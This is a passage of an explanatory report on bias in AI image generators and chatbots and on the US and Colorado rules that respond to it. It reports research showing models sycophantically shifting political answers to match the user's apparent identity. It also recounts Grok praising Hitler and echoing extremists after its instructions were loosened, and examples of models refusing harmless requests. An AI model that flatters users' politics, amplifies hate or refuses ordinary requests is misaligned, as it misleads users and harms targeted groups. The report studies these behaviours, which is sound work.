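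Matching the distribution works for the soldier but leaves hard choices about the doctor. The right distribution depends on which country's doctors the user had in mind, and Baum and Villasenor point out that realistic street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should show different people. Matching would also preserve imbalances in jobs such as car repair, where women make up 4% of the American workforce, and girls who never see a woman in a job may conclude they don't belong there.

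In the clearest cases, the generator can follow the wording of the request. Someone who asks for a white couple should get one, and a novelist who asks for a Black officer in an imagined German army should get that too. But the word "doctor" specifies neither sex nor race, so something else must determine them. If the developer adds no rule, the training images will.

A generator can apply the standards in order, following what the user states, then what the context implies, and choosing a mix only when neither settles the question. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes roughly this policy. It says the generator should follow attributes the user specifies even when the result is historically inaccurate, and that no single balance is correct for unspecified attributes. This order does not resolve every case. One complaint against Gemini was that it drew women of colour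 when asked for "a Swedish woman". Some Swedish women are women of colour, so one such picture would be accurate, but a set with no white women would misrepresent Sweden.

### Whether mitigation has to distort the truth

Some critics took the episode as proof that reducing bias means misrepresenting the world. Others thought Google had pursued a reasonable aim clumsily. Meta made the same mistake when its image generator produced racially diverse Founding Fathers.

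*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) provides the best support for the first view. In it, Wan, Wu and colleagues asked DALL·E 3 to draw participants in historical events, then checked whether each picture correctly included or left out each of seven racial groups. Adding a call for diversity to the prompt lowered the model's accuracy from 65% to 56–57%.

But the plain prompts already gave wrong results about a third of the time, so removing the diversity instruction would not have made the generator historically reliable. The researchers kept the instruction and had a language model consult Wikipedia passages about who took part before the generator drew anything. Accuracy rose to about 69%, higher than with the plain prompt. That favours the second view, though looking up facts adds a step to each request.

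OpenAI's later results suggest the same conclusion. The table compares DALL·E 3 with the image generator OpenAI built into GPT-4o in 2025. The first two rows cover prompts for one person, such as "a doctor". The last row gives the share of pictures that matched expectations for prompts such as "the founding fathers", where showing a diverse range of people would be inaccurate.

| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
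|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Male | 86% | 79% |
| Matched the expected group | 92% | 97% |

The last figure did not fall, which suggests that variety doesn't always come at the expense of truth. The comparison can't show that better mitigation caused the improvement, because GPT-4o was also a more capable generator and OpenAI chose the test prompts. Variety was also limited, since GPT-4o drew the same sex in all 20 attempts for more than half of the prompts that asked for one person.

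For some jobs, the first view is also wrong about the direction of the error. Only 3% of the judges Stable Diffusion drew were women, which was too low whether the right figure was the real share of 34% or an equal share of 50%. Drawing more women would have made its pictures more accurate, up to 34%.

Asking for diversity in the prompt remains a crude tool. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested such instructions on five image generators. Google's Imagen 4.0, a successor to the generator behind the 2024 pictures, drew only white CEOs from a plain prompt and no white CEOs when the instruction was added. Women rose from 0% to 100% of the CEOs drawn by Grok-2, from Musk's company xAI. The exact percentages mean little with only ten pictures per prompt, but swings from one extreme to the other are hard to attribute to chance.

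The accusation that Google's generator avoids white people does not fit its later behaviour. In early 2026 Roberto Balestri tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, using four prompts such as "a person" and "someone". Software classified 96% of the people in both generators' pictures as white and found no Black people in Gemini's 1,600 pictures. Gemini drew women 94% of the time. GPT Image 1.5 drew them 29% of the time overall, ranging from under 1% for "a human being" to 73% for "someone".

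These generators didn't repeat the 2024 mistake on such prompts, but they also didn't show the range of people Google had wanted. Balestri used the companies' programming interfaces, which may not rewrite prompts the way their chatbots do, and did not test historical scenes. The results therefore don't show whether Google corrected its diversity rule or dropped it.

The companies could settle such questions by publishing the same measurements for each new generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports how often the system let through sexual, violent and political images that broke its rules. Unlike the 2025 document, it gives no figures for the race or sex of the people the system draws, or for historical accuracy.

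## Chatbots accused of political slant

The critics who called Google "woke" over its pictures make a similar complaint about what chatbots write, and research gives them some support. Since 2023, researchers have given political questionnaires to language models, and most of the models' answers have leaned left. A common explanation is that the people whose ratings developers used in training preferred liberal answers. Newer experiments confirm the lean but cast doubt on what the questionnaires measure, because the same model answers quite differently when the user claims to be a Republican.

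### Who the model thinks is asking

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models from five developers and collected 30,990 responses. They used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on an economic and a social scale, along with a shorter quiz and 1,540 poll questions from the Pew Research Center. They compared each model's answers to the poll questions with those Democrats and Republicans had given between 2017 and 2021 to see which party's were closer.

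Suppose a question has four answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", and the model picks the second. If Democrats split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% across the four (the figures are invented), the model's answer is on average 0.75 steps from a Democrat's. If Republicans split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, it is on average 1.2 steps from a Republican's. The question then counts as one where the model is closer to Democrats, and it would count the same however small the gap between the two distances.

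All six models leaned left on all three instruments. Their answers were closer to Democrats' on 57% to 63% of the poll questions, and on 70% to 77% of the 500 questions that divided the parties most. Törnberg and Schimmel then asked those 500 questions again, adding a sentence before each about who was asking.

| Who is asking | Questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
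| A university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the above |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Claiming to be a conservative Republican lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. It also moved five of the six models to the right of centre on the Political Compass Test, while GPT-4o stayed on the left. Claiming to be a progressive raised the share by 10 to 17 points. The conservative claim had about eight times the effect of the progressive one, measured by the average distance between the models' answers and each party's.

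### Sycophancy or a built-in lean

Törnberg and Schimmel think that part of the models' liberal lean is sycophancy. A list of multiple-choice policy questions looks like research, and when they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. They also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. The models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time when the asker was unidentified, 87% when the asker was a declared progressive, and 19% when the asker was a declared conservative. On this account, a model given only a questionnaire already treats the asker as a liberal, so its answers change little when the asker claims to be one.

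The rival explanation is that training gave the models their lean, and that they also defer to anyone who announces a political identity. That would produce much the same figures, because a model that already sides with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions can't move much further left. At the midpoint of each range in the table, the progressive's sentence moved the models 58% of the way to 100% and the conservative's moved them 61% of the way to zero, so the two effects are about equal by this measure.

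Törnberg and Schimmel reply that a fixed ideology should make a model harder to move, yet the models that started furthest left moved furthest right for a conservative, with a correlation of 0.80. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a model that starts further left has further to move to reach the same place, which explains some of the correlation. With only six models, 0.80 also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

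One of the researchers' own checks favours the explanation that the slant is built in. They described the asker as a student doing homework, an ordinary American or a retiree. The student description made no difference, and the other two moved the answers to the right by only about 7% as much as describing the asker as a conservative did. If the slant came mainly from tailoring answers to suit academics, the retiree description should have moved the answers further, unless the models also tailor liberal answers to retirees.

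The data can't settle the matter because no prompt is neutral. Any wording suggests some kind of asker, so nobody can observe how a model would answer without that cue. A model's apparent guess about what the asker wants may also just be the answer the model itself favors. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that they have not shown the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt. Both explanations probably apply, in unknown proportions.

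A third possibility is that the models took "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel think this explains some but not all of the shift. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) avoided the ambiguity by putting the user's identity in a background profile, as a personalized chatbot might, and asking 13 models to comment on invented news items about policy. The answers still shifted with the user's politics. Stating an opinion shifted them too, but the models most easily swayed by an opinion were not necessarily those most easily swayed by an identity. When users supplied both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts.

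A conservative who has told a chatbot about his politics may rarely see the left-wing answers that audits record. The chatbot may instead agree with him, which is a different fault and harder for him to notice.

### Scores that depend on the format

How the questionnaire is given also affects the result. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight small and medium-sized open models in 300 configurations, varying the language (14 in total), the instructions, the order of the options and the way the model had to mark its answer. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but scores shifted considerably with the wording of the instructions, the language, the answer format and whether the model could reason in its own words before choosing. A study that uses one English prompt therefore captures only one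 of a wide range of possible scores.

The test's owners keep its scoring secret, so Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 sets of random answers to the website and worked out the formula from the resulting scores. Only 18 of the 62 statements affect the economic score, while 43 affect the social score. Each economic statement therefore counts for more, and someone who answered at random would typically score about two points from the centre of the economic scale, which runs from −10 to 10. One statement, on restricting monopolies, affects neither score.

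Their method averages each model's results over different orderings of the options, so a model that picks answers at random ends up at the centre. Some of the smallest models scored close to it, which could be mistaken for moderate views, although they were barely responding to the questions. The centre also does not represent the midpoint of public opinion, which differs between countries and has changed since the test was created in 2001. The test's makers do not appear to have revised it much since then.

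The models scored left, which the test's format does not explain. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 right-wing statements in the test and 20 left-wing ones, so a model that tended to agree with everything would score slightly to the right.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

People rarely ask chatbots to fill in questionnaires, and both companies have built tests closer to ordinary use. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) defines bias by how the chatbot behaves rather than by its political position. It lists five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side where several are legitimate, and refusing political questions without good reason. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from angry liberal to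 angry conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

The older models scored 0.138 at worst, and the GPT-5 models about 30% lower. Neutral questions produced little bias. Angry liberal questions biased the models more than angry conservative ones, which seems to be the opposite of what Törnberg and Schimmel found. Both results can be true if the models start somewhat to the left. A conservative user then shifts them a long way, but across the center, so they usually end up closer to it than after a progressive user's smaller shift to the left.

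OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including recipes and computer code, showed signs of political bias. A rate of 0.01% would be 100,000 responses in every billion. If one response in 200 touched on politics, it would also be 2% of the political responses.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test closer to a correspondence audit. The company sent each model 1,350 pairs of requests written from opposing political sides, such as a request for an essay supporting the Republican position on healthcare and another for an essay supporting the Democratic position. The two answers counted as even-handed if they were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

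| Model | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic did not rank its own models first, which counts in its favour. But it tested Claude with its standing instructions, which ask for even-handedness, and tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably change the scores.

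Llama 4 Maverick came last on this test but was the model nearest the centre when Törnberg and Schimmel gave it the Political Compass Test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on this test but scored clearly left on the Political Compass. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still side with one when asked for its view, so neither test can replace the other.

Newer models have also been accused of slant. According to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the Washington Post examined answers on about 29 contentious issues and found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning views 43% of the time, both sides 47% of the time, and never only right-leaning views. These figures look far worse than the companies' own, partly because every one-sided answer counts as slanted, including any on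 issues where the evidence is one-sided.

### Models that grade models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the pairs in Anthropic's test, including its own. One objection is that a grader with a political lean will miss the same lean in others. If it rates progressive arguments more highly, it may pass a pair in which the conservative essay is weaker.

Anthropic responds that graders from different companies mostly agree. GPT-5 gave the same verdict as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But consistent graders can still be inaccurate. Nearly all the models researchers have tested lean left, so two of them could agree because both miss the same slant. A better check would be to have Republicans and Democrats grade the same pairs and see whether either group disagreed with the AI grader more often. Neither company reports having done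 this.

In the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude failed such pairs. Llama's 66% therefore depends partly on how much is required of an even-handed answer, which is as much a political judgment as a grading one.

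Fu and colleagues also used three models as judges, but compared each tested model's answers with its own answers under other conditions. If a judge places every answer two points too far left, the error is the same in both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This is a good reason to trust measured shifts more than measured positions.

### Grok in July 2025

Developers can change a chatbot's politics by rewriting its standing instructions. xAI did this with Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, had complained that Grok repeated the views of the established media. In early July 2025 the company added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white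 hatred. xAI deleted posts, withdrew the instruction and apologized a few days later.

The company blamed an update that had restored old instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Looser restraints were therefore only part of the cause. Grok was also echoing extremists on X, much as the models in the experiments echoed a declared conservative. The wording was a poor guide too, because "politically incorrect" can describe an unwelcome statistic or an ethnic slur, and one sentence gave the model little basis for telling them apart.

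The episode doesn't show that every attempt to correct a left-wing lean will end this way. Four months later, Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test. But that test compares how a model treats the two American parties, so it would not detect praise for Hitler if the model gave it to everyone.

### The executive order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok's posts. It lets federal agencies buy only language models built on two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritizing historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments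 unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The administration bases its case on examples. Besides Google's pictures, the order cites a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races, and another that would not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. It says the government should be slow to regulate what companies sell to the public but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy for an agenda. Vendors can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing the judgments built into their models, which is a fairly light requirement.

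Critics object that the order's definition of neutrality is one-sided. The only dogma it names is DEI, which it defines to include the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Those are political terms, but researchers also study them. If an official asked a model why large employers contact applicants with Black names less often than otherwise identical applicants with White names, a truthful answer would have to consider racial bias. An agency could read the neutrality principle as discouraging this.

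A defender can point out that the ban on partisan judgments also applies to conservative ones. The Office of Management and Budget also dropped the words "such as DEI" when it restated the principle in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). But David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had described DEI as the order's main target, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*. Trump has also used the label "woke" for something other than slanted answers. 商傳媒 reports that he applied it to Anthropic after the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

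To implement the principles, M-26-04 requires every vendor of a language model to supply its acceptable use policy, a document describing the model and its known risks, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. For riskier uses, an agency can also ask for the model's standing instructions, content filters, bias test results and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The memorandum gives paired political prompts, the kind Anthropic uses, as an example of a bias test. Agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

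The rules do not bind national security systems, though the budget office encourages agencies to follow them there. They also exempt models under free open-source licences, which agencies should still check, and AI that contractors use only for their own administration. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) criticizes the memorandum for requiring too little. Vendors test themselves, complaints usually go to the vendor, and agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Her main example is Grok, which a coalition that includes her organization told the budget office had promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points. Yet as of March 2026 the administration was expanding its use of Grok,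 which xAI had agreed to supply for 42 cents an agency. The rule's even-handed wording has little effect if officials apply it only to slants they dislike.

### What agencies have done since March 2026

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) followed on 8 May. It requires new AI contracts to include a clause on the principles and systems to be tested for bias before staff use them. For now, it does not cover the contracts under which outside organizations run the department's national laboratories.

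The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, had more difficulty. Its March draft clause asked contractors to make commercial efforts to comply. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that the June draft removed this qualifier and required contractors to ensure compliance. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that language models produce probable answers and can't guarantee accurate ones.

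The GSA largely gave way. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity and no longer bans partisan judgments. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October. It covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* by the law firm Wiley.

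*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports reactions to the changes. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement, was relieved and said they showed how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation thinks the government should test models for bias but doesn't know what "ideological content" means. She worries that officials could call any view ideological and refuse to work with a company that expresses it. A vendor that depends on federal contracts might then adjust the model it sells to everyone, which would affect speech well outside the government.

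The Pentagon followed the order more closely. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a 20 October memo in which the Pentagon calls compliance mandatory and supplies template contract wording that each branch can adapt to the risk.

### Three meanings of neutrality

People in these disputes use "neutral" in at least three senses. It can mean treating both sides equally, taking the midpoint of public opinion, or following the evidence. The table applies each sense to a factual question and a moral one.

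| | Are people causing most of the current global warming? | Should the state execute murderers? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | As strong a case for no as for yes | The best case for each side |
| Midpoint of opinion | Whatever the average voter believes | A compromise, such as execution for the worst murders only |
| Fidelity to evidence | Yes | No verdict, but the facts about deterrence and wrongful convictions |

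Treating both sides equally suits the moral question of whether a murderer deserves to die, but it misleads on global warming because it presents the two answers as equally well supported. Following the evidence works for warming but can't settle the moral question, even if everyone agreed on how many murders an execution deters. Taking the midpoint of opinion works poorly for both. It makes a fact about warming depend on a poll, and its answer on executions would differ between Texas and France, which abolished the death penalty in 1981. Yet a questionnaire that scores a model by its distance from each party's voters comes closest to the midpoint standard.

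The developers combine the other two. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate throughout and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI penalizes one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which questions those are, and the two sides often disagree about that. The administration treats systemic racism as a dogma, while many social scientists think they can measure at least part of it.

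A chatbot that agreed with every user would meet two of the three standards. It would help both sides equally, and its answers to the whole public would average out near the midpoint of opinion. It could fail only the remaining standard, which checks answers against the evidence and applies only to questions of fact.

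## Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination and its repeal

While the federal rules on "woke AI" affect only what agencies buy, Colorado tried to regulate the AI that private employers, lenders and landlords use to make decisions about people. In May 2024 it became the first American state to pass a comprehensive law on AI, the Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 24-205), which aimed mainly to prevent discrimination. The state repealed the act two years later, before it took effect.

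### What the 2024 act required

The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. Consequential decisions were those about education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. It defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a trait such as race, sex, age or disability.

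Developers, which build the systems, and deployers, which use them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act did not require equal results, so a lender whose tool turned out to disadvantage older applicants would not have broken the law if it had taken reasonable steps to prevent that. The act presumed that companies had taken reasonable care if they followed its procedures, though the state could try to prove otherwise.

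Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* lists the main procedures the law required. Developers had to disclose to deployers, the public and the state attorney general how they evaluated and mitigated algorithmic discrimination. Deployers had to adopt a risk management policy and complete an impact assessment every year. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, data and performance, whether the system posed a risk of discrimination, and what the deployer had done about that risk. Most deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from these two duties.

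The act didn't specify which measure of fairness to use or how large a gap between groups was acceptable. A company could have defended a tool on the grounds that its scores were calibrated, while critics attacked its false positive rates.

### From delay to repeal

The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, legislators who tried to revise it could agree only to delay it until 30 June. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which criticized the Colorado act and told the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

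xAI, the developer of Grok, sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month. Levi and Ghaemmaghami, in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, note that federal authorities had never before joined a suit against a state AI law. The two plaintiffs and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then jointly asked the court to suspend its deadlines. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge approved the pause on 27 April. Colorado could not penalize companies for anything they did until two weeks after the court ruled on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. The judge did not decide whether the act was constitutional.

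On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189), which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It covers almost the same kinds of decision but drops most of the duties about discrimination.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Automated tools that materially influence one |
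| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None |
| Deployers' internal checks | Risk management policy and yearly impact assessment | Records kept for three years |
| What developers tell deployers | Uses, limitations, and how they tested for and reduced discrimination | Uses, known risks and limitations, and categories of training data |
| Rights after an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
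| Enforcement | State attorney general only | State attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

The 2024 act already provided for human review on appeal, though Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe it as new in 2026. 商傳媒 reports that the new act divides liability between developers and deployers according to fault when someone sues under the state's discrimination laws. This conflicts with Levi and Ghaemmaghami's statement that the act does not mention discrimination. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended. This rule partly answers, for Colorado, the question of vendor liability in the Workday case.

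Weiser's office published draft rules for the new act on 11 August and a revised draft on 6 October. One of the main questions is when a tool "materially influences" a decision. If software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50 applications, it clearly does. If the recruiter reads all 500 and glances at the ranking afterwards, the answer depends on the threshold the rules set. The August draft offered both a low threshold and a high one.

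Business groups want more time to comply. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final rules appear. Weiser had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that the promise doesn't bind Weiser. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. As of 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the act to take effect on 1 January (*A view from DC*, 2026).

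### Whether the 2024 act compelled speech

xAI argued that building a model is an "expressive act" protected by the First Amendment. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* explains the company's claim that the act would have forced it to change its training data and system prompts to suit the state's views. The complaint said developers would have to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). xAI also objected to the required disclosures.

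This argument is weak for software that decides who gets an interview. Discrimination law regulates the decision, even when a company expresses it in words or numbers. In 2006 the US Supreme Court said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring regulates conduct rather than speech, even though it would force an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". The 2024 act exempted chatbots whose terms of use prohibited discriminatory or harmful content, unless they played a substantial part in a consequential decision. It would not have covered most of what chatbots write about politics.

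xAI has a better case where people use one model for many purposes. An employer can screen résumés with the same model that other people ask about immigration, and retraining it to treat applicants equally might change its answers on immigration too. But the developer's duty extended only to risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses". A developer that didn't want to alter its model could have declined to offer it for hiring, at the cost of losing those customers.

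### Whether preventing disparate impact requires discrimination

xAI also claimed that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The broader argument, which the Trump administration makes against all disparate-impact rules, is that companies facing liability for unequal results will protect themselves by adjusting decisions by race or sex. The state would then be causing the discrimination that the Constitution forbids it to practise. Justice Antonin Scalia made this argument about federal employment law in 2009. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, issued by the agency that enforces federal consumer protection law, adopts it and claims that balancing results between groups is the only reliable way for a company to protect itself.

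But a company can sometimes reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently by race, as the maker of the hospital algorithm did by changing what the algorithm predicted. Companies could have shown reasonable care in this way, so the act did not require racial balancing. It might still have encouraged some balancing, because setting a different threshold for each group is quicker than finding something better to predict, and a regulator who looked only at the gap between groups could not tell which method a company had used.

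The challengers had a stronger argument against the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which excluded the use of AI solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". An employer could therefore use race or sex to recruit more widely for those purposes but not for others. Colorado could have deleted this exemption and kept the rest of the act.

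Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact since April 2025, when an executive order told them to stop using it as far as possible. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the doctrine properly covers only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The office also thinks employers should have to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, according to Knappenberger's *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026). The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the opinion misdescribes how courts apply the standard and misreads the statute, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). On 7 August the FTC announced that it would bring no more disparate-impact claims. It also modified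 three earlier settlements, as Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* reports. The EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December to rescind the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. It also ended the reports on employees' race and sex that it had used for six decades to look for discrimination, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Rejected applicants can still sue, but they will have less government help in proving a disparity.

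### Compliance costs and hidden discrimination

Industry critics called the 2024 act unworkable and said it would burden small companies most. The second complaint is plausible because an impact assessment costs roughly the same however many people a tool scores. At a hypothetical $10,000 per assessment, a company that screened 200 applicants a year would pay $50 per applicant, while one that screened 100,000 would pay 10 cents. The exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees would have spared the smallest companies but not one with 60. Crenshaw complains that Colorado has published no estimate of compliance costs even for the narrower replacement. Without such figures, it is hard to say whether the savings from repeal justify the loss of protection.

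Discrimination by race, sex or age was already illegal, so opponents could also say that the act added paperwork to existing law. The act's defenders answer that people can rarely use existing law against software they can't examine. The Workday case supports them, since the plaintiffs have struggled to get the data they need.

The 2024 act would have required deployers to assess their AI systems for discrimination every year. But applicants would not have received the assessments, and only the attorney general could have enforced the act. Its value would have depended on how often the attorney general's office asked for assessments and acted on them. New York City's experience with its hiring law suggests that such enforcement can't be taken for granted.

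The new act gives individuals more information but makes less available to anyone looking for a pattern of discrimination. Suppose a tool advances 30% of applicants under 40 and 20% of those over 40. A 55-year-old rejected by the tool will learn that the employer used it, and she can correct a wrong employment date and ask a person to reconsider. But she won't learn the two rates, which the act doesn't require the employer to calculate, so she may not discover that the tool disadvantages people her age.

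### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

Executive Order 14365 also directed the FTC to explain how federal consumer law applies when states require companies to alter "truthful outputs". The agency responded on 1 July 2026 with a proposal, which it voted 2–0 to release for public comment.

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) assumes that AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers. A company that secretly steers its system toward another goal breaks that promise and may deceive its users, even if it does so to comply with a state law. It can avoid this by clearly disclosing that it puts other objectives ahead of those its users would expect. The FTC adds that a state law is "impliedly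 preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal law, meaning that federal law overrides it even without an express provision.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* explains that the FTC is targeting deliberate choices to put something else ahead of accuracy without telling users, not ordinary mistakes. The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to correct "historical injustices" when it answers factual questions.

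The theory fits that example well. Someone who asks which soldiers served in an army in 1943 expects the historical answer, so a company that hid a rule changing that answer would be misleading them. The theory fits hiring software less well, because the customer is an employer that has to obey discrimination law and is unlikely to be surprised that the vendor tried to reduce disparities.

In its proposal, the FTC also criticizes Colorado for duties the state had repealed almost seven weeks earlier. The proposal names the replacement act, SB 26-189, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*. But in the passage quoted in Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC says Colorado requires companies to avoid output that might lead to disparate impacts. That resembles the duties in the repealed 2024 act. The new act requires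 notices, records and human review, none of which would make a company alter a model's output.

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) makes three objections. First, only Congress can override state laws in this way, and it has repeatedly declined to block state AI laws. Second, consumers expect companies to obey the law and not to discriminate, so a company that does both does not deceive them. Third, algorithmic discrimination is itself likely to be an unfair practice under Section 5, because it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

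The FTC's own proposal somewhat strengthens the first objection. If disclosure is enough to prevent deception, a company can obey both a state law and Section 5, which makes a conflict between them harder to show. For the second objection, EPIC cites a poll in which 75% of people supported making companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing doesn't discriminate. The poll shows what people want from the law rather than what they assume about a product, though the two are probably related. The FTC rejected the third objection a week later, when it declared that Section 5 does not cover discrimination. It had taken a different view as recently as 2023, in a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, when it said the company's facial recognition had particularly harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women customers.

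Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation object to the FTC's proposal on free speech grounds in their *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). They compare it to an agency ordering newspapers that promise to report the truth to change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer. They think the FTC is taking a political side by singling out "so-called 'equity'" as an improper goal, and warn that a later commission could use the same power against model outputs about vaccines or the climate.

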